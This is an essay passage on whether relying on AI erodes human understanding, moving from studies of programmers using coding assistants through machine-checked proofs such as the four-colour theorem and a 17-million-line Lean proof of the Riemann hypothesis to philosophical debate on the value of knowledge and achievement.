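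People who are given an explanation of code may still not engage with the code itself. Some participants in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) read the AI's explanation almost in place of the code. One said that the explanation took longer to read and that they missed vital information the code would have given them.

These findings suggest that engagement matters more than the tool, but they do not prove it, because people chose how to work. Those who already understood more may have found it easier to test and question the model's output. In the zic-zac-zoe study, the students who reviewed each file had scored 0.71 on a web programming quiz beforehand, and those who accepted changes automatically had scored 0.60. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to delegate everything or to question the model about its code, and then test both groups.

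Oertel and colleagues describe three memory experiments outside programming, run by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff with 172 people each. Cognitive offloading improved people's performance on the task but made them do worse on a memory test they were not expecting. When people had to offload but knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared. So people who use an outside aid can still remember if they intend to. It is less certain that the same is true of understanding a program.

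Shen and Tamkin's participants knew, according to Anthropic, that a quiz would follow, but those with AI still learned less. The participants were also told to work as fast as they could, as many programmers do anyway. Some said afterwards that they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention to the library.

The loss view describes what often happened when people wanted to finish a task quickly, and the relief view describes what a few managed when they used the model to help them understand. Many more may be able to do the same. But the students in the zic-zac-zoe study mostly preferred the agent, even though they realised they understood their code less well. One rarely reviewed its changes, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run.

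## Proofs that no human has read: from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

The programs in these experiments were short enough that the programmers could have read all the code they handed over. But mathematicians have accepted some proofs that nobody can read from beginning to end. They began arguing fifty years ago about what they gain from such proofs, after two colleagues used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem about maps.

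### Colouring maps with a computer

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, who had studied mathematics in London, coloured a map of the English counties and found that he needed only four colours to give different colours to any two counties that shared a stretch of border, not just a corner. He wondered whether four colours would be enough for every possible map. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that they are, a result known as the four-colour theorem.

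Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. A formula by Leonhard Euler implies that every map contains a country with at most five neighbours.

If that country has three neighbours or fewer, we can leave it out and colour the rest of the map, which is smaller and so needs only four colours. The neighbours use at most three of them, so the country can have the fourth, and this map did not need five colours after all.

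A country with four neighbours is harder to colour, because the neighbours may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. Alfred Kempe found a solution in 1879. He followed every chain of adjoining red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If no chain reaches the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along all of them turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the country in the middle. If a chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along every chain that starts at the green neighbour frees green.

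Kempe thought he could deal with five neighbours in a similar way, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake. Appel and Haken replaced this last case with a list of well over a thousand larger groups of countries. They showed, largely by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one group on the list. They then used a computer to show that the smallest such map could not contain any of these groups, because there was always a way to turn a four-colouring of a smaller map into one of the whole map. The computer checks took more than a thousand hours.

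Anyone who has followed Kempe's trick can answer what-if questions about it, such as whether it would work on a doughnut-shaped planet. It might not, because green and yellow countries could connect round the other side of the ring, and some maps on a doughnut need seven colours. Nobody understands the thousand-odd groups this well, and for most of them people know only that the program succeeded.

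The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning read it through and check each step. He argued that counting it as a proof changed the meaning of the word, because mathematicians now believed a theorem partly on the strength of a computer experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius named Simon. His colleagues can follow Simon's early proofs, but later he just reports that he has checked something too long for them to check. They come to accept "Simon says" as a reason, so they know these results by testimony. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way to check it and not part of what makes it a proof, so another reliable way of checking would do.

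Later work supported Teller's view. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues produced a simpler version of the proof with 633 groups, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that he had checked the whole proof with a proof assistant. If mathematicians had wanted only certainty, this check should have satisfied them. But William Thurston, a leading geometer, had written in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He thought it showed that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes his description of his profession: "What we are producing is human understanding."

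Appel and Haken still understood a great deal, because they had devised the strategy and knew what each calculation was supposed to establish and why it mattered. Their computer, much like a pocket calculator, carried out a well-defined operation that they had chosen.

### Finishing somebody else's proof

Thomas Hales's proof about another old puzzle made formal checking attractive to mathematicians who cared mainly about certainty. In 1998 he proved, with large computer calculations, that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest way to pack equal balls. After years of work, the referees were only 99 per cent certain that he was right. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which means writing it in a language that a proof assistant can check. The project finished in 2014.

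Maryna Viazovska solved the corresponding problem in eight dimensions in 2016. She proved that the densest packing is an arrangement known as the E8 lattice, in which every ball touches 240 others. Her proof was short enough for experts to read, and they did not doubt it, but some volunteers decided to formalize it anyway.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an American institute that promotes this kind of technology, describes what happened next in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026). Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began the project with Viazovska in early 2024. The team wrote a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language, translated it into Lean piece by piece, and invited the public to help in summer 2025. They also welcomed AI, and when companies offered machine-written code, the volunteers revised it to their own standards and added it to the project.

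One of these companies, Math Inc., contributed in November 2025 and then fell silent. A few weeks before publishing his essay in March 2026, Avigad saw Hariharan come into his office looking pale. Hariharan had just learned that Math Inc. had been working in secret and that its agent, Gauss, had completed the formal proof. Gauss then verified the related theorem in 24 dimensions without further help from the team.

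Avigad considers the formalization on its own "close to worthless", since nobody had doubted Viazovska's proof. The volunteers had wanted to revisit her ideas, understand them better and build libraries of definitions and lemmas that others could use. Machine-written proofs tend to be long-winded and to serve only the task at hand. The team therefore feared that once the company declared the project done, nobody would have a reason to turn the code into something useful. They also feared that their group, mostly young researchers, would not get due credit for the two years of planning that Gauss had relied on.

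In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) shows that the first fear does not depend on AI. Bessis, a mathematician who left academia, announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of a slide. He hoped someone younger would write it up, but later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

The parties to the sphere-packing dispute settled it fairly amicably. Math Inc. worked with the project's leaders on how to share the credit in its announcements, and promised to help revise the code openly until it met their standards. The mathematicians gained two verified theorems and a lot of raw material, but lost the chance to work through the remaining steps themselves. Nobody measured how much they would have learned from doing so. Avigad thought it too early to tell how the arrangement would turn out, but said that something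 important would be lost if AI got in the way of enjoying and understanding mathematics.

That loss was limited, because people already understood why Viazovska's theorem was true. In November 2026, mathematicians received a formal proof of a theorem that nobody had known how to prove.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, have no divisors except themselves and 1. They become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so near a million about one number in 14 is prime. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes are below any number. For a million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498.

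The Riemann hypothesis is, in effect, the claim that this estimate is never far out, however high one counts. For any number x above 2,657, it implies that the error is less than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π). When x is a million, this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. Kit Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the primes never stray too far from the expected pattern, although nobody can predict where the next one will be.

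Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859, using the zeta function. For large enough s, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ..., and Riemann extended it to complex numbers. He found that its zeros, the points where it equals zero, control the errors in the estimate. Each zero adds a sort of wave to the error, and the wave grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. Riemann guessed that, apart from some harmless zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, every wave grows like x^(1/2), or √x.

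In Mathlib, the large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain, the hypothesis takes two lines:

```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, the Riemann hypothesis is that any complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the trivial zeros.

Hardly anyone doubted this. Computers had found trillions of zeros, all consistent with the hypothesis, and Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". But calculations can mislead in number theory. Apart from very small numbers, the estimate above gives slightly too many primes in every case anyone has computed directly. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it eventually gives too few, and then switches back and forth infinitely often.

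### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

Their argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a simpler, related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then N × m is at most D, so N is at most D/m, a limit that tightens as m grows. But repetition is closely tied to differentiation, and nobody knew how to differentiate whole numbers in a way that would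 make the argument work for primes.

Alpöge had plans for the problem from his student days. He guided the work towards a simple setting in which some new ideas succeeded, and then towards a version of it that might apply to the primes. Claude then took the lead, proposing to imitate repeated zeros with very long chains of a construction from the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Alpöge knew little about the advanced part of that theory. Neal McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge published the proof in Lean before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and said that he would try to understand it and write it up properly.

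The proof was 17 million lines long. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably understand very little.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and confirmed that the proof was correct. The volunteers had checked four things.

They began with the statement, because a proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so someone could prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 by taking x to be 0. This is also why the definition above excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined and Lean assigns it an arbitrary value. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had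 described it more than a year before, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Next, dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers and got identical results. Volunteers then used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines matched the one in Mathlib. Finally, they exported the raw proof, so that no malicious code in the original could interfere, and ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

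Andrew Sutherland (2026) logged his checks of the proof at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without error, and the main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. One independent checker checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, but the checking programs determined whether each step was valid.

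Within about a day, mathematicians knew that the most famous conjecture in their subject was true. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent user of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Appel and Haken had understood their own strategy, but here even the person who had steered the work could explain only parts of it.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

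The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose that the ideal proof is intelligible and shareable, and not merely a formal derivation that a machine accepts. For most of history, they point out, proving a theorem required grasping the ideas that make it true. Those ideas grew out of existing mathematics, and other people could learn them and build on them. A proof also frees its readers from having to trust someone's word, because in principle anyone can check it.

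This is Tymoczko's objection with a different emphasis, and Teller's reply still applies to part of it. People who run a checker on their own computers do not have to take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for anything. They do have to trust the checker and the computer, just as mathematicians who read a long proof have to trust their own concentration. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

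A second proof announced on the same day showed how much difference this can make. Alessandro Masullo released what McBurnett describes as an all-human proof of the hypothesis, 940 pages long. About ninety people joined a public project to translate it into Lean with the help of coding agents, and they found that 293 of its statements were wrong as printed. More seriously, they showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so Masullo had in effect assumed what he set out to prove. Of the two proofs, his was the one in a form that people could read, and it failed. An intelligible argument is easier for people to check, but it can still be wrong.

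The machine's proof was also useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a test for whether a number is prime. Later work showed that about 106,000 quick trials are enough for a 100-digit number, because if the number is not prime, at least one of them is certain to show it. This guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Other tests with guarantees exist, but the new proof gives Miller's test one too. Nobody had to understand the proof for this to happen, just as mathematicians regularly use theorems whose proofs they have never read.

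De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that something is missing. The formal proof provides more certainty than almost any proof in a journal, but it does not yet show people why the theorem is true. It seems clearer to call it a proof that people do not understand than to deny that it is a proof.

De Toffoli and Duede also describe a dispute about professional conduct. In June 2026 an interdisciplinary group published the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for using AI in mathematics. The group asks people, for instance, to follow open-science principles and to affirm that authors are human. According to Collas, it also asks that collaborations with industry meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and complains that language models often fail to cite the work they draw on. De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians think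 AI companies have ignored much of the declaration.

Collas suggests four questions for any company that announces a theorem: whether independent people checked the proof, whether others fixed the formal statement before the work began, whether the understanding is public as well as the proof, and whether other mathematicians have someone to ask about it. Alpöge's announcement clearly satisfies only the first two. He published everything he had in Lean, but this did not include a readable explanation. He is a named person who can answer letters and give seminars, and Collas found no such person when OpenAI announced ten solutions in August. However, there was a good deal Alpöge could not yet answer.

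### Theorems as residue

Collas goes further than De Toffoli and Duede. He considers human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its by-products. Universities count theorems because they are countable, which did little harm while nobody could prove a theorem without understanding it. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, similarly calls proofs a proxy for understanding. If machines can produce proofs without anyone understanding them, proofs stop being a good measure of understanding.

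On this view the machine has taken nothing away. Number theorists still understood on 21 November everything they had understood on the 19th, and they had a new theorem as well. But Collas thinks that mathematicians rely on their understanding to decide where to look for new results, and that the search deepens their understanding. If machines do the searching and people only choose problems and check results, he expects people to lose the judgment they need to choose problems, so that a field could "move faster and understand less, at the same time."

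Thurston's best evidence comes from his work on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, which did not involve computers. In the 1970s he proved so many results about them that within a couple of years people were advising each other not to enter the field. Colleagues told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it, though he insisted that plenty of interesting questions remained. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching others the background they needed, and that subject flourished. One field's history is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that a flood of correct proofs can drive people away, and that whoever produces the proofs can help prevent this.

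Collas's argument is weaker where he says machines cannot produce understanding. He defines understanding as something people have, so the claim is true by definition. His case depends on whether machines can help people acquire it, and he thinks they can. He writes that a doctoral student with an AI system can now find out in an afternoon that they were asking the wrong question, which used to take months.

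People might also have gained understanding by solving the problem themselves. Ernst Kummer proved many cases of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1847 with his new theory of ideal numbers, and versions of his idea are now standard in algebra courses. Many hoped for something similar from the Riemann hypothesis, and Yates compares the feeling now that it has been proved to waking up to find that a mountain outside the window has gone. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador adds that, so far, the proof seems not to have needed a new kind of mathematics. If that is right, mathematicians no longer have the hypothesis as a reason to invent one.

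### Understanding a proof after the fact

In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, which McBurnett quotes at length, Tao predicted that proofs would go from scarce to abundant. He wanted mathematicians to care less about who proves a theorem first and put more effort into digesting proofs, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. He calls the last stage canonicalization, when a theorem is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", and considers it the most valuable part of the process.

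Mathematicians have sometimes replaced an obscure proof with a clearer one, which is some encouragement about proofs that no human has read. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored it, and it had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages, but he had compressed the proof to save on printing costs, and few people could follow it. Students now usually learn the theorem from the later ideas of Évariste Galois, which also explain which particular equations such a formula can solve.

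A recent case suggests that people can start to understand a machine's discovery immediately if it is short. The Jacobian conjecture concerned rules such as the one that moves each point (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another rule undoes it by moving (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space around each point, and for this rule it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that whenever a polynomial rule has the same non-zero determinant everywhere, another polynomial rule undoes it. Alpöge refuted it with a counterexample, which Collas dates to 20 July 2026 and counts among the achievements of machine search.

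Any counterexample to this conjecture must move two different points to the same place. To check one, a person only has to work out the determinant and substitute the two points. This shows that the conjecture is false but not why it fails. So a proof can be easy to survey and still explain nothing, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that length is the only trouble with the Riemann proof. Collas reports that mathematicians soon began asking what they could learn from the counterexample about the original statement, and Tao was among those who worked on understanding it. They investigated how it works even though a machine had helped to find it. But a single counterexample is much easier to understand than 17 million lines.

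People have nevertheless made quick progress on those lines, according to McBurnett. By the end of November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines and had added a reading guide. Reading the proof at a line per second would take about ten working days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter version. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account, which specifies the steps still taken on trust. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

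Machines have evidently helped to produce the explanations as well as the proof. But Tao described AI's record on exposition as "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. A readable account also does not show that anyone understands the theorem, and number theorists will have to pass the same kinds of test as anyone else before they can say that they do.

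In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has much the same symmetry as Riemann's zeta function but has zeros where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out for the zeta function. A valid proof of the hypothesis must therefore use some property that their function lacks, most likely that the zeta function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Someone who understands such a proof should be able to point to the step that would fail for Davenport and Heilbronn's function and explain why. A reader who can only follow each line and agree that it is valid might not be able to do this.

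The number theorist Andrew Granville holds that understanding comes from hands-on work, and he would presumably doubt that reading 45 pages is enough. The programming experiments partly support him, because the people who took an active part usually understood the work best. But they don't show that people have to discover a proof themselves to understand it. Students learn calculus very well without inventing it, though they have to solve a lot of problems. Rubinstein and Adriazola also did more than read, because they had to decide what their accounts should explain and what they could leave out.

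How many people will do this work depends on how it is rewarded. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming theorems about the flow of fluids before they had written an account that others could follow. This practice rewards being first even more than journals used to. Sanderson proposes instead that universities credit a new and compelling explanation as they used to credit a new proof. McBurnett quotes Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who compare AI to strangers who bring a philosopher's stone to a city whose money is gold. Once anyone can make gold, it no longer works as money. Etingof and Gerovitch expect that mathematicians will likewise earn recognition for teaching and explaining instead of for proofs.

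Those who welcome the change think mathematicians could end up understanding more than before. Avigad asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped to settle the great open problems, and urges his colleagues to take charge of the technology instead of fighting it. The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a gloomy talk on the subject in August, but a month later, in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he described how universities and other institutions could deepen human understanding as machines take over more of the proving. McBurnett notes that within ten days of the announcement the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to further families of numbers, though the result still depended on three published theorems that Axiom had not formalized.

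Axiom's extension suggests that, when AI systems do much of the work, a method can spread to new problems before mathematicians understand why it worked on the old one. Alpöge takes the difficulty of his proof as a sign that mathematicians do not yet have the right concepts. If he is right, the explanation Buzzard is waiting for may need definitions that nobody has written, and mathematicians could start looking for them in the 17 million lines.

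## Whether knowing is good in itself, and in what sense it is a human good

Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof, yet Buzzard and many of his colleagues still want to know why it is true. If they are missing something that matters, understanding must be good for more than its uses. Philosophers have defended that idea since Aristotle, and it supports an argument against leaving too much thinking to machines:

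1. Understanding is an achievement, and nobody can achieve it on someone else's behalf.
2. Achievements are good for the people who make them, apart from any use they have.
3. A machine's having an answer does not by itself give any human being this good.
4. Therefore people who leave a question to a machine can lose something good, even if the machine finds more truths than they would have found.

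The word "can" is important here. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, took away at most the chance to gain understanding by solving the problem. Other goods may also matter more than understanding. A patient would rather recover because of a machine's diagnosis than stay ill while the doctor tries to understand the disease better.

### Why nobody can understand on someone else's behalf

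In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows the way. Saying that knowledge comes from a reliable source does little to explain why it is better than true opinion. Zagzebski compares knowledge to espresso, since a good cup tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a more promising answer. An archer may hit the target by luck or because she shot well. Only the second is an achievement, and achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not. Ernest Sosa, John Greco and others think knowledge is an achievement of this kind, a true belief that someone holds because of their own intellectual ability.

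Testimony is awkward for this view. Jennifer Lackey imagines a visitor who arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult passer-by she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Anyone who learned from the Lean community's announcement that the Riemann hypothesis is true is in the same position.

Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard think that understanding is a better candidate for special value than knowledge. Kvanvig argues that a definition of knowledge needs an extra condition to exclude beliefs that are true by luck, such as reading the right time from a stopped clock, and he sees nothing valuable in that condition. Understanding requires a person to grasp how their beliefs fit together, which he considers clearly more valuable. Berit Brogaard replies that he is comparing understanding of a whole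 subject with knowledge of single facts, and that knowing a whole subject would include the same grasp. Even if Brogaard is right, the argument about machines still stands, because it can be restated as an argument about knowing a whole subject.

Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* calls important and revisionist. He imagines an archer who hits a target through skill, unaware that hidden forcefields protect every other target on the range. Her success is an achievement even though she was lucky in her choice of target. Similarly, a driver might see a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. Pritchard thinks the driver's belief that it is a barn is also an achievement, but too lucky to be knowledge. He concludes that knowledge is not the same as achievement, and that understanding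 is a kind of achievement. The barn example is less secure than it used to look, because in one survey most professional philosophers said that the driver does know it is a barn.

In *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, Carter and Gordon think the special value of understanding belongs to understanding a whole subject. According to them, Pritchard thinks that understanding why something is so always involves a strong achievement, which means overcoming a serious obstacle or using considerable ability. They disagree, and counterexamples are easy to find. Someone who sees a ball hit a window understands at once why the glass broke. If Carter and Gordon are right, people lose little when they let a machine explain one broken window, but they lose a great deal if they never learn any physics.

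Another example, from Carter and Pritchard, is of an expert guitarist who tells an amateur exactly how to play a difficult riff. The amateur then knows how the riff goes but still can't play it, because testimony doesn't pass on the skill. Explanations are similar, in that listeners still have to connect them with things they already know. Boyd's baseball fan did this in a second, but a beginner may take years.

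The first premise is therefore right that nobody can grasp something for another person. It does not follow that people must discover something themselves to understand it. A machine could make the discovery, explain it well, and leave people only the last and easiest part of the work. Whether that would be a loss depends on what makes achievements good.

### Knowing for its own sake

Aristotle opens his *Metaphysics* by claiming that all human beings by nature desire to know. As evidence, he mentions the pleasure they take in their senses, above all in sight, even when they don't intend to act on what they perceive. He then compares two kinds of healer. One has noticed that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and several others who had the same illness. The other knows what those patients had in common and why the remedy works. Aristotle admits that the first healer may do better in practice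 than someone with theory but no experience, because doctors treat individuals. But he calls the second wiser, because the second knows the cause and can teach it.

Aristotle admired understanding even where it was less useful. But a natural desire for knowledge doesn't prove that knowledge is good, since people also naturally desire more sugar than is good for them.

In the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that contemplation is the best human activity, because people can keep it up longer than any other and love it for its own sake, since nothing comes of it beyond the contemplation itself. By contemplation he means thinking about what one already understands, and he expects those who know to pass their time more pleasantly than those who are still inquiring. This makes his view hard to use as an argument against handing inquiry to machines. If a machine did the inquiring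 and explained what it had found, Aristotle's philosopher might have more to contemplate.

In a 2024 column on AI for the magazine Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues instead that people rightly value the search for knowledge apart from its results. She says that working for knowledge teaches people to tolerate frustration, weigh evidence and examine their own prejudices, and she fears that shortcuts will weaken their capacity to learn. Her case is partly about usefulness, since these virtues are effects of learning. People might acquire some of them in other ways, perhaps by learning the guitar.

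Knowledge may be valuable only because it is useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives examples of its usefulness: people use their knowledge of local geography to get to work, and farmers use their knowledge of the seasons to decide when to plant. Evolution could have made people curious because curiosity is usually useful. Sometimes ignorance is more useful than knowledge. A hiker who has to jump a ravine to reach safety may jump further if he wrongly believes that he can't fail.

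In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis lists knowledge as one of seven basic goods, alongside life, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He thinks it is self-evident that knowledge is good in itself and not merely useful, so he offers no proof, but he argues that denying it is self-defeating. On his account, a sceptic who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having for its own sake puts this forward as true, and as worth knowing because it is true, so she is already treating truth as good in itself.

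A sceptic who denies that knowledge is good in itself might say so only to save other people from years of pointless study. She would then value this truth for its effects and would not contradict herself. A claim can also be true even if nobody can consistently assert it. For example, nobody can truthfully say aloud "I am silent", but people are often silent. Finnis's argument works best against someone who debates the value of knowledge purely out of interest, as plenty of philosophers do.

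It may be better to ask the sceptic what she would choose if usefulness were not at stake. Most people who find out that a friend has been lying to them for years would rather know, even if the friendship was pleasant and the lie did no further harm. The sceptic could still say that they value having an honest friend rather than the knowledge itself. Cases like this make it plausible, but don't prove, that people care about truth for its own sake.

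### The experience machine and the result machine

Another opponent thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, and that understanding is good only because people enjoy it. The standard reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a person floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brain that make them feel exactly as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. The machine could also give them the thrill of grasping a proof they had not grasped. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, because he thought people want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that human beings did not make.

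People may have other reasons to refuse Nozick's machine, such as disliking change. Felipe De Brigard tested this in a 2010 paper by asking students to imagine that they had always been in such a machine and to say whether they would want to leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, or that they were rich artists there, only about half wanted to leave. Nozick's example is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems. Even so, if pleasure were all that mattered to people, it would be odd for so many to give up a life they knew to be pleasant for one they knew nothing about.

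Loukides enjoyed his animations, but it bothered him that he did not understand Dijkstra's algorithm. A hedonist can point out that being bothered is unpleasant, but Loukides was bothered only because he already cared about understanding the algorithm.

Nozick also imagined a result machine, which would produce in the world any result a person would have produced themselves. A coding agent is closer to this than to his experience machine. The programs it writes are real and other people can run them, so nobody is deceived. Nozick thought something would still be missing, and that the most disturbing thing about such machines was "their living of our lives for us".

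He did not explain how much of their lives people need to live for themselves. Few of us feel that a washing machine is living our lives for us, although it produces a result we would otherwise have produced ourselves. Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* offers a way to distinguish such tasks from the ones we need to do ourselves. She defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a result, where difficulty is a matter of effort. In her view, achievements are good mainly because they exercise capacities central to being human, above all reason and will. So it can be worth climbing a mountain even if a cable car goes to the top.

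If Bradford is right, a machine that removes the effort from a piece of reasoning also removes much of its value to the reasoner. This supports the loss view more than Aristotle does. But if effort is what counts, a programmer could apparently improve a day's work by making it needlessly hard, for example by typing with one hand.

The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, adapt Bradford's account and try to avoid this result. They draw on work by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt, who hold that the effort or sacrifice something takes adds to an achievement only if it is not arbitrary. Finding an easier way can even be an achievement itself. Danaher and Nyholm also don't think that an achievement requires great effort. If Mozart could write an opera more easily than a lesser composer, his opera may be no less of an achievement.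 A professional runner may struggle less in a marathon than an amateur, but she has committed herself in other ways, through years of training and time away from her family.

This modification matters for programmers. Someone who has written systems for twenty years may see in a moment why an agent's design will fail. If we count only the effort of that moment, they have achieved very little, but their judgment also draws on those years of work. A beginner who accepts the same design without understanding it has spent as little effort and has no such experience to draw on.

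### Who has to do the knowing?

People who call knowing a distinctively human good may mean that only human beings can know, that knowing is part of a good human life, or that it matters to human beings that some human being knows. The argument about machines depends mostly on the second claim.

Human beings are probably not the only animals that can know things. In the 1990s Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and worms, which the jays prefer. Jays that had learned that worms rot went back for the worms after a few hours but for the peanuts after five days. They apparently knew what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Sosa calls roughly this "animal knowledge", a true belief that comes from ability. He distinguishes it from reflective knowledge, which also requires some grasp of how reliable one's own belief is.

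Another kind of knowledge is knowing what an experience is like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that nobody can know what a durian tastes like until they have tasted one. A language model that has read every description of the fruit would presumably lack this knowledge, but an orangutan that eats durians would have it. A model can, however, know a great deal of number theory that no orangutan knows. Different creatures and machines seem to have different kinds of knowledge, many of which are not exclusive to people.

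Mudd suggested in 2024 that only human beings understand, citing Noam Chomsky's view that human intelligence explains things and considers what could and could not be the case, while machine learning merely describes and predicts. That was a reasonable description of many systems then, but it is harder to apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude proposed the construction that made the argument work. *Machine understanding* (2026), by philosophers and cognitive scientists, suggests replacing the general question of whether machines understand with more exact ones. Understanding is a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who claims that a machine understands should specify the system, the target and the relation.

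Aristotle thought that the gods contemplate too, and that people who contemplate are exercising something divine in themselves, so he did not think understanding was exclusive to humans. The argument doesn't need it to be exclusive either, just as friendship is no less good for people if dolphins also have friends. Even if Claude understands why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that is somehow good for Claude, Buzzard still doesn't understand it.

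The second premise does require that knowing, or at least understanding, be part of a good human life. Finnis holds this view, as do Aristotle and Bradford in their different ways. It doesn't imply that understanding is the most important good or that everyone should pursue it all the time. Finnis thinks that no basic good outranks the others, so a person may reasonably give up physics for friendship or religion.

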